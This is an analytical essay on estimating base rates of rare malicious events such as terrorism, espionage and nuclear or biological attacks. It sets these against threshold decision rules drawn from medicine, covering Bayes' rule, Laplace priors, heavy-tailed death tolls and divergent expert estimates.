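# Unknown base rates of rare malicious events and decisions made by threshold

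## Base rates, evidence and the point at which to act

A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at a particular case, such as the share of adults who have a disease, of containers that hold contraband, or of years in which a country suffers a terrorist attack. Any screening programme depends on a base rate, even if nobody writes it down. An airport or an office that grants security clearances gathers some evidence about each of many people, nearly all of them innocent, and has to decide whom to stop. The standard method for such decisions in medicine and statistics combines the evidence with the base rate to get a probability, and recommends acting if the probability is high enough.

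Doctors can often take the base rate from published surveys of patients. People who screen for spies, terrorists or would-be poisoners usually have no such surveys, and their estimates of the base rate can differ by factors of a hundred or a thousand. Starting with a case where every number is given helps show why this matters.

### A test on a million people

Suppose a million people take a test and ten of them are malicious. The base rate, π, is the share of cases that are malicious, before we consider any evidence about an individual case. Here it is 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.00001. The test flags 90% of malicious cases (its sensitivity) and 1% of innocent cases (its false positive rate).

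| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,990 | 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are malicious: 9 out of 10,009, or about one in 1,112. It is this low because malicious people are so rare, not because the test is faulty. The test wrongly flags only 1 per cent of innocent people, but there are nearly a million of them, so about 10,000 are flagged alongside the nine malicious ones. Perfect sensitivity would add a single true flag. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from one innocent person in 100 to about one in 111,000.

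The likelihood ratio, Λ, sums up the strength of the evidence. It is how many times likelier the evidence is if the case is malicious than if it is innocent, and for a flag on this test it is 0.90/0.01 = 90. Bayes' rule, the theorem that tells a reasoner how to revise a probability on new evidence, then takes a very short form, which the medical textbook chapter *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives as the easiest one to calculate with:

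posterior odds = prior odds × Λ

Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds of malice here are 10 to 999,990, or 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 90 gives 1 to 1,111, as in the table. The same rule applies to a clean result. Malicious people pass this test 10% of the time and innocent people 99% of the time, so Λ for a pass is about 0.1, and anyone who passes is roughly a tenth as likely to be malicious as before.

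The theorem is not in dispute, but the chapter warns about two assumptions people make when they apply it. The first is that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same whatever the base rate, although a test may well catch advanced disease more often than early disease. The second is that when several tests are used in sequence, the second test's errors are independent of the first's, which hardly anyone checks.

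The same arithmetic applies to computer security. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small installation whose machines write a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from an intruder. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would bother to respond. Axelsson noted that figures on attempted intrusions were hard to get, so the 20 records were an assumption, based on two intrusions a day leaving about ten records each, which did not seem unreasonable.

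### The base-rate fallacy

People who solve such problems in their heads tend to err in the same direction. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) opens with a puzzle modelled on one by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. A witness says it was Green. The court tests the witness, who identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

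The witness's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the prior odds are 15 to 85, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17 and the probability that the witness is right is 41%. Across three studies with 147 people, the median and most common answers were both 80%. People who gave that answer had used only the witness's reliability and ignored the proportions of cabs. Neglecting the base rate in favour of evidence about the case is called the base-rate fallacy.

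Bar-Hillel tried some 45 problems on about 1,500 people, most of them applicants sitting Hebrew University's entrance exams, who had every reason to try hard. People still ignored the base rate when the order of the information or the numbers changed. They left it out because it seemed irrelevant to the case, but used it when they could read it as a cause of the outcome. Bar-Hillel also discusses preventive detention. Because violence is rare, a person detained as potentially dangerous is more likely than not harmless, an argument that the lawyer Alan Dershowitz and others had made a few years before.

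The fallacy is an error of omission, and doing the sum corrects it. But the sum needs a value for π.

### The action threshold

The right action depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the probability. A 1 in 1,112 chance that a passenger is carrying a bomb is ample reason to open the bag but a very poor reason to imprison the passenger.

Let p be the probability that a case is malicious once the evidence is in. Acting on an innocent case has a cost, C: delay, a lost job, a detention. Acting on a malicious case averts a loss, B. Compared with doing nothing, then, acting brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Acting is the better choice when

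p × B > (1 − p) × C

and solving for p gives the action threshold:

p* = C/(C + B)

Above p* it is better to act, and below it better not to. In odds the rule is simpler still: act when the posterior odds exceed C/B. Joined to Bayes' rule, this becomes

π/(1 − π) × Λ > C/B

and the whole decision sits in that one line, with the base rate and the evidence on the left and the stakes on the right. In the count above, acting on a flag pays only if B is more than about 1,111 times C.

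The rule comes from medicine. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Their better-known paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), covers cases where a further test is available, and it has two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and in between test and act on the result. The reasoning behind the lower threshold also applies to screening. If even a positive result would leave the probability under p*, the test cannot change what anyone does, so there is no point in running it. This happens easily with rare conditions. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of screening people without symptoms, where a probability under one in 1,000 before the test may still be under one in 100 after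 a positive result, too low to change the treatment.

C and B are differences between outcomes, though they are easy to misread as the total losses from the two mistakes. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives them from four outcomes (treated or not, sick or not). B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without, and C is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without. B is smaller if acting against a real attacker is expensive or only sometimes succeeds.

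To use the rule, a decision maker has to decide how many innocent people it is acceptable to stop in order to stop one malicious person. A threshold of 1% means accepting 99. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* reports that many physicians would start blood thinners at a 5 to 10% chance of a clot in the lung if the patient could not safely have the definitive test. Those physicians in effect accept treating between 9 and 19 people without a clot for each person who has one. As the chapter notes, it is hard to express the balance of harms as one number. The rule also requires C and B to be in the same units, which is difficult when one is an hour's delay and the other is a few hundred deaths.

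Choosing the number is a value judgement rather than a technical matter. Scurich, John and Burns make this point in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, and add that aviation security officials already choose a trade-off implicitly, perhaps one that not everyone affected would accept. Doctors do not follow the formula very closely either. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, it often gives thresholds that look implausible beside the ones clinicians act on. This may mean that clinicians err, or that people weigh harm and benefit in ways the simple version leaves out.

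Many tests give a score instead of a yes or no, so somebody has to pick the cutoff, x, above which a case is flagged. Lowering x catches more malicious cases and more innocent ones. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* places the best cutoff at the score that a malicious case is (C/B) × (1 − π)/π times as likely as an innocent one to produce, and Scurich and colleagues use the same kind of product to set thresholds for passengers. The cutoff should therefore be stricter when malice is rarer. An agency that chooses x also commits itself to some combination of π and C/B, even if nobody there has put a number on either.

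### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

All of this assumes that the decision maker knows π. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases in which the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual for anyone to form such a group.

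Knight thought his distinction between risk and uncertainty made no practical difference to a person facing a single, isolated case, who would turn an opinion into something like a probability and treat it as one. If he is right, a security official with a rough guess at π should put it into the formula and act on the result. But Knight added that hardly any decision is really isolated, except one that stakes a person's whole fortune or life.

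Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued against treating a guess as equivalent to a known probability. He was criticizing the statistician Leonard Savage, who had shown that anyone whose choices obey a few plausible axioms behaves as if they had a definite probability for every event. Ellsberg's best-known example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered a choice between $100 if a drawn ball is red and $100 if it is black, most people choose red. Offered a choice between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow, most choose black or yellow.

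No single estimate of the number of black balls fits both choices. Preferring red in the first bet means acting as if there were fewer than 30 black balls, while the second choice makes sense only if there are more than 30. Both favoured bets have exactly known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. Ellsberg called the uncertainty about the other bets' odds ambiguity, and argued that many reasonable people, without expecting the worst, deliberately act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimate. Whether they are right to do so is disputed, and Savage's defenders can reply that the pattern is a mistake, however common. But the urn does show that careful people can choose differently when 30 is their best estimate than when they know the number is 30, and the formula for p* does not account for that difference.

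Everybody agrees that Ellsberg's urn holds 90 balls and that between 0 and 60 of them are black. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND Corporation study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), gave the name deep uncertainty to a messier condition, in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. For a base rate the trouble lies mostly with the probabilities, so below, the term means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities needed for the decision. For example, two agencies may each be quite sure of their own π and still have no shared number on which to act.

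### Harm that someone intends

Rarity alone does not produce deep uncertainty. Doctors have a fair idea of how many people have some extremely rare diseases. A malicious event differs from a disease or an accident because a person chooses it, hides it, and may change plans on learning how the defence works.

People choose to commit malicious acts, so the frequency of these acts can shift with a grievance, a war or a newly available weapon, and last decade's rate is a weaker guide to the next than it would be for house fires. Concealment distorts the calculations more. Researchers measure a medical test's sensitivity by comparing it with a second, better test that they assume reveals the truth, such as an X-ray of the coronary arteries for heart disease. Even then, the results vary widely. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* lists 13 studies of CT scans for the spread of lung cancer, with sensitivities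 from 29% to 95%. No comparable reference test exists for spies. An uncaught spy stays in the records as an innocent employee, which makes the count of spies too low and the tests look better than they are.

The attacker's reactions then make the defender's numbers unreliable. Axelsson points out that an intruder may gradually train a detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal, which lowers its sensitivity without any change to its settings. Scurich and colleagues learned from specialists at the US Transportation Security Administration that the agency picks passengers for expedited screening partly at random, instead of accepting everyone above a fixed score. This keeps an adversary from working out which profile always gets through, a precaution that is unnecessary when screening for a disease.

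So π is both the hardest term to measure and the one the defender controls least. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, if malice is a thousand times rarer than the screener believes, the true posterior odds are also about a thousand times lower, however good the test. Sometimes the stakes are so lopsided that the decision is the same either way. Otherwise, the choice of π determines who gets stopped, and the evidence has very little effect. What happens to the threshold rule when π can be estimated only to within several powers of ten?

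## Estimating a base rate from few or no recorded attacks

The estimates span several powers of ten mostly because the records are thin. Some of the attacks that worry governments most have never happened. Their absence is still informative, because an attack that happened every other year would have turned up by now. How far below that rate the estimate should be depends largely on what the estimator assumed beforehand.

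### Fifty quiet years

Suppose a country has kept good records for 50 years and has never suffered a particular kind of attack. Let π be the share of years that contain one. Dividing attacks by years gives an estimate of 0/50, which would make the attack impossible, and hardly anyone believes that. Pierre-Simon Laplace's remedy was to add one imaginary year with an attack and one without before dividing, which gives 1/52, or about 1.9% a year. *Rare Events* (2009), a study by the JASON panel of scientists for the US Defense Department, states the same rule for an urn. After drawing N white balls and no black ones, a person with no other information should put the chance of another white ball at (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is less than 1.

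Laplace's rule is Bayes' rule applied to π itself. The estimator begins with some belief about every possible value of π between 0 and 1, called a prior, and a convenient family of priors is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). The weight that it puts on each value of π is proportional to

π^(a−1) × (1 − π)^(b−1)

and its average is a/(a + b). Now the record comes in, with k attack years out of n. If the true rate is π, the chance of exactly that record is π^k × (1 − π)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this chance. The exponents add up, so the result is another Beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its average is the new estimate:

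(a + k)/(a + b + n)

In effect, a is the number of imaginary years with an attack and b the number without one. Laplace set both to 1, which makes every value of π equally likely at the start. Harold Jeffreys set both to 0.5, so that the result is the same whether one works with probabilities or odds. Someone who already thought an attack unlikely might choose Beta(0.01, 0.99), which has a mean of 1%.

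| Prior | Estimate with no record | After 50 quiet years | After an attack in year 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.02% | 1.9% |

After 50 quiet years, the highest estimate is 98 times the lowest, although all three people used the same record. With k = 0, the numerator is just a and the denominators are 51 or 52, so the ratio of two estimates is nearly the ratio of their values of a. More waiting won't settle the disagreement in anyone's lifetime, because a person who began with Laplace's prior would need about 5,100 quiet years to reach 0.02%.

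A single attack would bring the three estimates within a factor of two of each other, because their numerators would become 2, 1.5 and 1.01. Laplace's estimate would double, Jeffreys's would triple and the lowest would rise 99-fold. The lowest would rise so much because its prior, Beta(0.01, 0.99), puts about four fifths of its weight on rates below one in ten billion a year, and averages 1% only because it puts a small weight on very high rates. Fifty years without an attack rule out the high rates, and one attack then nearly rules out the tiny ones. Anyone who holds this prior is close to certain that the attack will never happen, and would have to abandon that belief after a single attack.

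A similar problem arises when an analyst divides a threat among many possible sources. Suppose an attack could come from any of 200 countries, and all five incidents so far came from the same one. Laplace's method adds one imaginary incident to every country's count, which gives that country a 2.9% chance of being the source of the next attack. Adding 1/200 of an incident to each count, another choice in the literature that JASON reviews, gives 83%. JASON warns that when there are many categories, any fixed addition of this kind nearly determines in advance how evenly the threat will appear to be spread across them.

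A statistician can put an upper limit on π without adding imaginary years to the record. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − π)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives a 95% confidence limit of approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for drug trials of more than 30 patients in which nobody suffered the harm being studied. For 50 quiet years the limit is 6% (5.8% without the approximation). If the true rate were higher than that, 50 quiet years in a row would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for other levels of confidence, and at 99% the limit rises to 8.8%.

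The rule gives only an upper bound on the rate. All three estimates in the table are below 6%, but so is a rate of one in a billion. The upper bound is not a fair estimate, because, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, drug regulators' use of the rule can make a side effect that nobody has seen look more common than it is.

### Per year, per group or per person

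The estimates so far assumed that years were the right unit to count. For the deliberate release of anthrax, JASON names two best-known incidents. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spread anthrax near Tokyo but had mistakenly used a harmless vaccine strain. In 2001 somebody, a US government employee according to JASON, mailed letters containing anthrax spores in the eastern United States. Suppose, for illustration, that there were no other incidents in 40 years, that 500 violent groups existed in that time, and that 10,000 people worked with anthrax in laboratories.

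Counting by year gives 2 attacks in 40 years, or 5% a year. Counting by group gives 1 in 500, or 0.2%, and excludes the letters because no group sent them. Counting by laboratory worker gives 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, and excludes the sect. Each figure is correct for a different question, and a laboratory that used the yearly figure to screen its staff would overstate the base rate by a factor of 500. JASON also doubts that the letters count as bioterrorism, since no terrorist group was behind them. Leaving them out halves the yearly rate.

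The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the threat. After fifty years with no unusual attack, Laplace's rule gives a 1.9% chance of one in the next year. If the analyst instead lists ten kinds of unusual attack and applies the rule to each separately, the chance of at least one next year is about 18%.

Even after one picks the right unit, the probability of an event changes with how one classifies it, and every person belongs to many classes at once. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects everyone, not only those who define probability as a frequency. An official who regards π as a personal degree of belief must still decide which past cases are relevant to it. Hájek thinks we solve part of the problem by accepting that every probability is relative to some condition,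 but concedes that we must still choose which condition to use in practice.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a standard example. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only ten have paid. The crowd includes ten former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The estimated chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Alfred is the only member of the narrowest class, Canadian former Scouts.

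Roth and Tolbert accept that no statistical method can settle Alfred's case, but argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes predictions about many people. If two models disagree about a large group, an analyst can check what happened to those people and learn that at least one model is wrong. That works for their example of patients returning to hospital. It helps much less with rare malice, because their test covers only differences large enough for the data to detect. One model might put a person's chance of being a spy at one in 100,000 and another at one in ten million. By the rule of three, an analyst could reject the higher figure only after confirming that none of about 300,000 people was a spy.

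### Spies who were never caught

US authorities charged 139 Americans with spying between 1940 and 1994, according to a 1997 study by Taylor and Snow. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that this count can be turned into a base rate by adding the spies whom agencies caught but kept quiet about and an estimate of those nobody caught, then dividing the total by the number of people who had access to critical information. The Council notes that the rate would differ between agencies and over time.

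The second addition is a guess, and it can be larger than everything else in the estimate. The 139 known cases are equally compatible with a total of 278 spies if the authorities caught half of them, 1,390 if they caught one in ten, and 13,900 if they caught one in a hundred.

The 139 known spies may also be a poor sample of all spies. Many were low-level staff who needed money and naively tried to sell a few secrets, and 38% of the spies caught since 1978 were on their first attempt. Careful spies are less likely to be among the 139, so a screening test that looks for similar people may be looking for clumsy spies. Taylor and Snow credit the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 with helping the authorities detect and prosecute more spies, so the number of known cases can also rise while the number of spies stays the same.

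Let d be the share of malicious cases that come to light. The record can then be used to estimate only π × d, not π or d separately. The ceiling for a blank record has to be divided by d, so if only one attack in ten comes to light, 50 years without a recorded attack give a ceiling of 58% instead of 5.8%. For a large bombing, d is practically 1. It may be far lower for espionage, or for a poisoning that doctors take for a natural outbreak. *Missing data as data* gives the example that no reports of burglary from 99% of a city's people is good evidence that burglary is rare, but much weaker evidence if it comes from only 10% of them. An agency can learn something about d by investigating people who aroused no suspicion.

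Counts can also be too high. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reviewed a US Justice Department list of 627 "terrorism-related" convictions from September 2001 to the end of 2015. The list included three men who had received two truckloads of stolen cereal. Only 280 of the convictions were under a terrorism statute, and only 70 were for planning or carrying out an attack on US soil.

### When one attack causes most of the deaths

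A base rate for attacks of any size may be a poor guide to the rate of the deadliest ones. Cato found that 230 foreign-born terrorists killed 3,046 people in the United States between 1975 and 2023. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused 2,979 of those deaths, or about 98%, and were 213 times as deadly as the next worst attack by foreign-born terrorists.

The average therefore depends on whether the sample includes September 11, 2001. Over the whole period since 1975, a person's annual chance of dying in an attack by a foreign-born terrorist was about one in 4.5 million, and from the start of 2002 it was about one in 157 million. Cato's 2026 update, written after five attacks that killed eight people during Donald Trump's second term, puts the current chance at about one in 85 million. The estimate also depends on which attackers are counted. If native-born attackers are included, about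 3,576 people have died since 1975, and the share killed on September 11 falls to 83%.

Death tolls from terrorist attacks are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but much more common than a bell curve would imply. A common model is the power law, in which the probability that an attack kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). With α at 2.4, roughly the value for terrorist attacks worldwide, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are only about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. It might therefore be possible to estimate the frequency of huge attacks from a long record of small ones, provided that the same process produces both.

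Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 to estimate the chance that at least one would kill 2,749 people or more, the toll in New York on 11 September 2001. They removed that attack, which left a truck bombing in Iraq with about 500 deaths as the largest. Then they drew 13,274 attacks at random from the remaining list, with repeats allowed, fitted a curve to those that killed at least ten, and calculated the chance from the curve. They repeated the draw, fit and calculation 10,000 times and averaged the results. With a power law as the curve, a deadly attack has about 27 chances in a million of being that large, which gives a 30% chance of at least one among 13,274 attacks.

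Two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, fit the data about as well and gave probabilities of 11% and 19%. Estimating where the tail begins, instead of fixing it at ten deaths, raised the power-law figure to 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. Clauset and Woodard concluded that the chance of an attack of this size over the 40 years had been between 11% and 35%, and that the attack was not a statistical outlier.

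Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 vary much more, because they also depend on how many attacks to expect:

| Deadly attacks a year, worldwide | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

In 2009, JASON made a similar calculation from an earlier version of the power-law fit and got 7% for the next decade. The two teams' estimates of the tail were nearly the same, but JASON assumed about 240 deadly attacks a year, the average since 1968, while Clauset and Woodard's middle row uses the 2007 level of 2,000, about eight times as many.

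In one of several replies published under the title *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Mohler agreed that the number of attacks affected the spread of the forecasts more than the choice of curve did, but showed that the curve matters too. For attacks with explosives, Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37% chance of one on this scale. Mohler fitted a separate line to the 43 deadliest bombings, which the single power law had matched badly, and got about 4%, but granted that 40 or 50 attacks might be too few to fit. The power law also implies a 5% chance that the worst of some 1,000 severe attacks kills about 12,000 people or more, and Mohler asked whether an attacker with a gun or a knife could kill that many.

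Schoenberg suggested a curve that some seismologists prefer for earthquakes, which falls faster for the largest events. Under that curve, 11 September might be an outlier, in which case smaller attacks would not show how often to expect one like it. Cui, Rohe and Zhang tested the method's margins of error by running the original code on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. Intervals that should have contained that probability 90% of the time did so about that often in four of their six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. Gill objected that the databases record almost only attacks that took place. They omit plots that the attackers cancelled, and governments sometimes have reasons not to disclose the ones they stopped. Clauset and Woodard had acknowledged this, and described their figures as probabilities given past efforts at prevention.

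The criticisms weaken any particular estimate more than they weaken the claim that the attack was not astronomically unlikely. Even with thousands of recorded terrorist attacks worldwide, competent statisticians' estimates for bombings of that size differed about ninefold. No single decade could show who was right, because a decade without such an attack would be unsurprising whether the probability of one was 4% or 46%.

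### Old records

Every method so far treats past and future years as samples from the same process. White's reply uses assassinations of American presidents to show how this can go wrong. By 1864 no American president had been assassinated, so a forecast from the record alone would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years. Laplace's rule does slightly better. After 75 years without an assassination, it gives a probability of 1.3% a year, or about half an assassination over the 40 years. Assassins had killed three presidents by 1901. By White's calculation, a forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected five assassinations in the twentieth century, but only one more president was assassinated in that time.

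Terrorism has changed at least as much. In Clauset and Woodard's data, the number of deadly attacks a year rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Gill lists other shifts, such as home-grown terrorism declining in Western Europe after groups like the Provisional IRA faded, and appearing in Eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse. JASON adds that mobile phones and the internet changed how terrorists communicate, and that what is true of the IRA may not apply to al-Qaeda. Clauset and Woodard wrote that it would be foolish to assume literally constant conditions over very long periods, but they thought the assumption reasonable for the whole world over 40 years.

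Using only recent years can make the record more relevant, but the shorter record may not be very informative. If only the last ten of the 50 quiet years resemble the present, the ceiling on π rises from 5.8% to 26%, and Laplace's estimate rises from 1.9% to 8.3%. The estimate from Beta(0.01, 0.99) is still only 0.09%, so the ratio between the two estimates hardly changes.

### Threats with a record and threats without one

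These difficulties are much milder for some threats. Banks handle huge numbers of card payments, and customers report the ones they didn't make, so a bank can estimate the base rate of card fraud and correct the estimate within weeks. Small terrorist attacks are common enough worldwide for some patterns to hold from year to year. For example, the share of deadly attacks that killed ten or more people stayed at around 8% while the number of deadly attacks rose twentyfold.

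JASON studied attacks with almost no record, especially those with biological or nuclear weapons. It concluded that nobody can validate a model that predicts events which have never occurred, and it rejected the suggestion that urgency justified relaxing the usual scientific tests. It also warned against estimating the chance of nuclear terrorism from the power law for attacks with bombs and guns. A rare process that has not yet produced an event does not affect that curve, however well the curve fits the recorded attacks.

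For biological attacks, JASON proposed collecting data on lesser events that might precede a catastrophe: hoaxes, statements of intent, purchases of restricted materials, failed attempts and small attacks. If the frequencies of the rarer and more common kinds were regularly related, analysts could extrapolate a little further, as seismologists do from small earthquakes to large ones. JASON acknowledged several obstacles. Seismologists disagree on whether large and small earthquakes have the same causes. A group may hide its work on weapons or, like Iraq under Saddam Hussein, have reasons to exaggerate it. No one knows whether hoaxes and small attacks belong to the same distribution as large attacks. Until someone shows that they do, any estimate of the rate of large biological attacks has to come from expert judgement.

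## Expert estimates and why they disagree

Experts can use evidence that a count of attacks leaves out, such as what terrorists have tried to buy, how hard a weapon is to build and how well governments guard the materials. But no formula determines how much weight each piece should get, and well-informed people can weigh the same evidence very differently. Experts disagree most about whether terrorists will set off a nuclear bomb, which no terrorist has ever done.

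### From one in three billion to more than one in two

*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) compares published estimates of the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack. They range from one in three billion, by the political scientist John Mueller, to more than one in two, by Graham Allison of Harvard. The paper gives both as annual probabilities and puts the gap at nine orders of magnitude, but neither Mueller nor Allison was estimating the chance for a single year.

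Allison forecast in a 2004 book that a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world within ten years was "more likely than not", and bet $51 against sceptical colleagues' $49 on it (Allison, 2018, *Nuclear Terrorism*). If the risk is the same every year, a 51% chance over a decade is about 6.9% a year.

Mueller's figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, his essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, lists 20 barriers that a group would have to pass in turn, including corrupting insiders to steal uranium, moving it across borders and assembling a skilled team whose absence nobody notices. If the group had a 50% chance at each barrier, its chance of passing them all would be just under one in a million (0.5^20). Mueller thought one in three at each barrier somewhat more realistic, which gives a chance of about one in 3.5 billion.

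Comparing the two requires knowing how often terrorists try. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) assumes 0.6 attempts a year worldwide. The table uses that figure to convert Mueller's estimates and also includes two of Bunn's.

| | As published | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Allison | 51% in ten years | 6.9% |
| Bunn, main example | 29% in ten years | 3.4% |
| Bunn, lower success rates | 8% in ten years | 0.8% |
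| Mueller, 50% at each barrier | one in a million per attempt | one in 1.7 million |
| Mueller, one in three at each barrier | one in 3.5 billion per attempt | one in 5.8 billion |

The highest annual estimate is about 400 million times the lowest. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss over a decade in Bunn's main example is $1.17 trillion. With the same cost and number of attempts, Mueller's lowest figure gives an expected loss of about $7,000 over a decade.

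### Bunn's model, step by step

Bunn's model is an event tree. The analyst splits an attack into steps, estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, and multiplies the probabilities along each branch. Engineers developed the method for systems such as nuclear reactors.

Bunn supposes that two groups in the world are both interested in a nuclear attack and capable enough to have some chance. Each has a 30% chance a year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or the material for one, which is where the 0.6 attempts a year come from. An attempt can take one of four routes:

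| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20% chance that an attempt yields a weapon or material. The group then has a 40% chance of turning what it has into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 5.6% chance per attempt. At 0.6 attempts a year, that comes to 3.4% a year and 29% over a decade. Bunn calls this one plausible set of values and invites readers who disagree to use their own.

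Some of the values rest on very little evidence. Bunn knew of three to six attempts in the previous 15 years, which is 10 to 20% per year for each of two groups, and used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Bunn assigns a large share of attempts to the black market because Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had both tried it and failed. The estimated chance of success there is 20%, though no known case of stolen bomb material appears to have involved a real buyer. Bunn grants that 20% may seem too high, but points out that competent thieves with buyers may be the ones who don't get caught.

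Downes and Hobbs object to inferring probabilities from two groups, neither of which succeeded. The objection is fair, but they misread Bunn's 30% for the black market as a yearly chance. It is the share of attempts that use the black market, so in Bunn's model a given group has a 9% chance of trying it in any one year.

Bunn also confuses a yearly probability with a probability per attempt. One example in the article is a counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the groups and lowers the others' chance of success by 40%. Bunn reports that this would cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%, but the calculation uses the yearly 3.4% instead of the 5.6% per attempt. With the right figure, the risk falls only to 15%. Bunn's other main example, better security at nuclear sites, lowers the risk to 14%. So on Bunn's assumptions the two policies are about equally effective, and counterterrorism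 looks better in the article only because of this error.

Errors in the inputs multiply just as the probabilities do. If an estimate is the product of five numbers, and each could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 3^5, or 243. Independent errors partly cancel, so a twelvefold error is more typical if the errors are independent. But experts who share a mistaken picture of terrorists will tend to err in the same direction at every step.

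The number of steps also affects how far estimates diverge. If Bunn's 5.6% came from 20 equally hard barriers, a group would have an 87% chance of passing each one. Mueller assumes 33% for his lower figure. Two people with these views might feel that they disagreed only moderately about any one barrier, yet their final estimates would differ by a factor of about 200 million.

Mueller's multiplication also ignores differences between groups. The probability at each barrier should be the chance for a group that has already passed the earlier ones, and such a group is probably more capable than most. Suppose half of all groups are competent and pass each barrier 90% of the time, while the other half pass each one 10% of the time. The average chance at a single barrier is 50%, as in Mueller's more generous case. But the competent groups pass all 20 barriers 12% of the time, so a group picked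 at random has a 6% chance, some 60,000 times Mueller's one in a million. Real groups may all be incompetent, as Mueller believes, but then the low estimate comes from that judgement, and the long list of barriers adds much less than it seems to.

### Surveys about biological attacks

Bunn's and Mueller's figures each reflect one person's judgement, but other researchers have surveyed many people. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) used this method in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* to ask 59 people who could be expected to know the subject how likely it was that, within ten years, an attack with a biological weapon would affect at least 100 people.

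The answers ranged from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%. Participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates, and baby boomers were more likely than younger participants to give high ones. The average therefore depends partly on whom the researchers invited, and a panel with more biologists would probably have produced a lower average.

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a forecasting tournament in which two groups' estimates also differed a hundredfold. Specialists in biological risk put the chance that engineered pathogens would wipe out humanity at 1%, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.01%.

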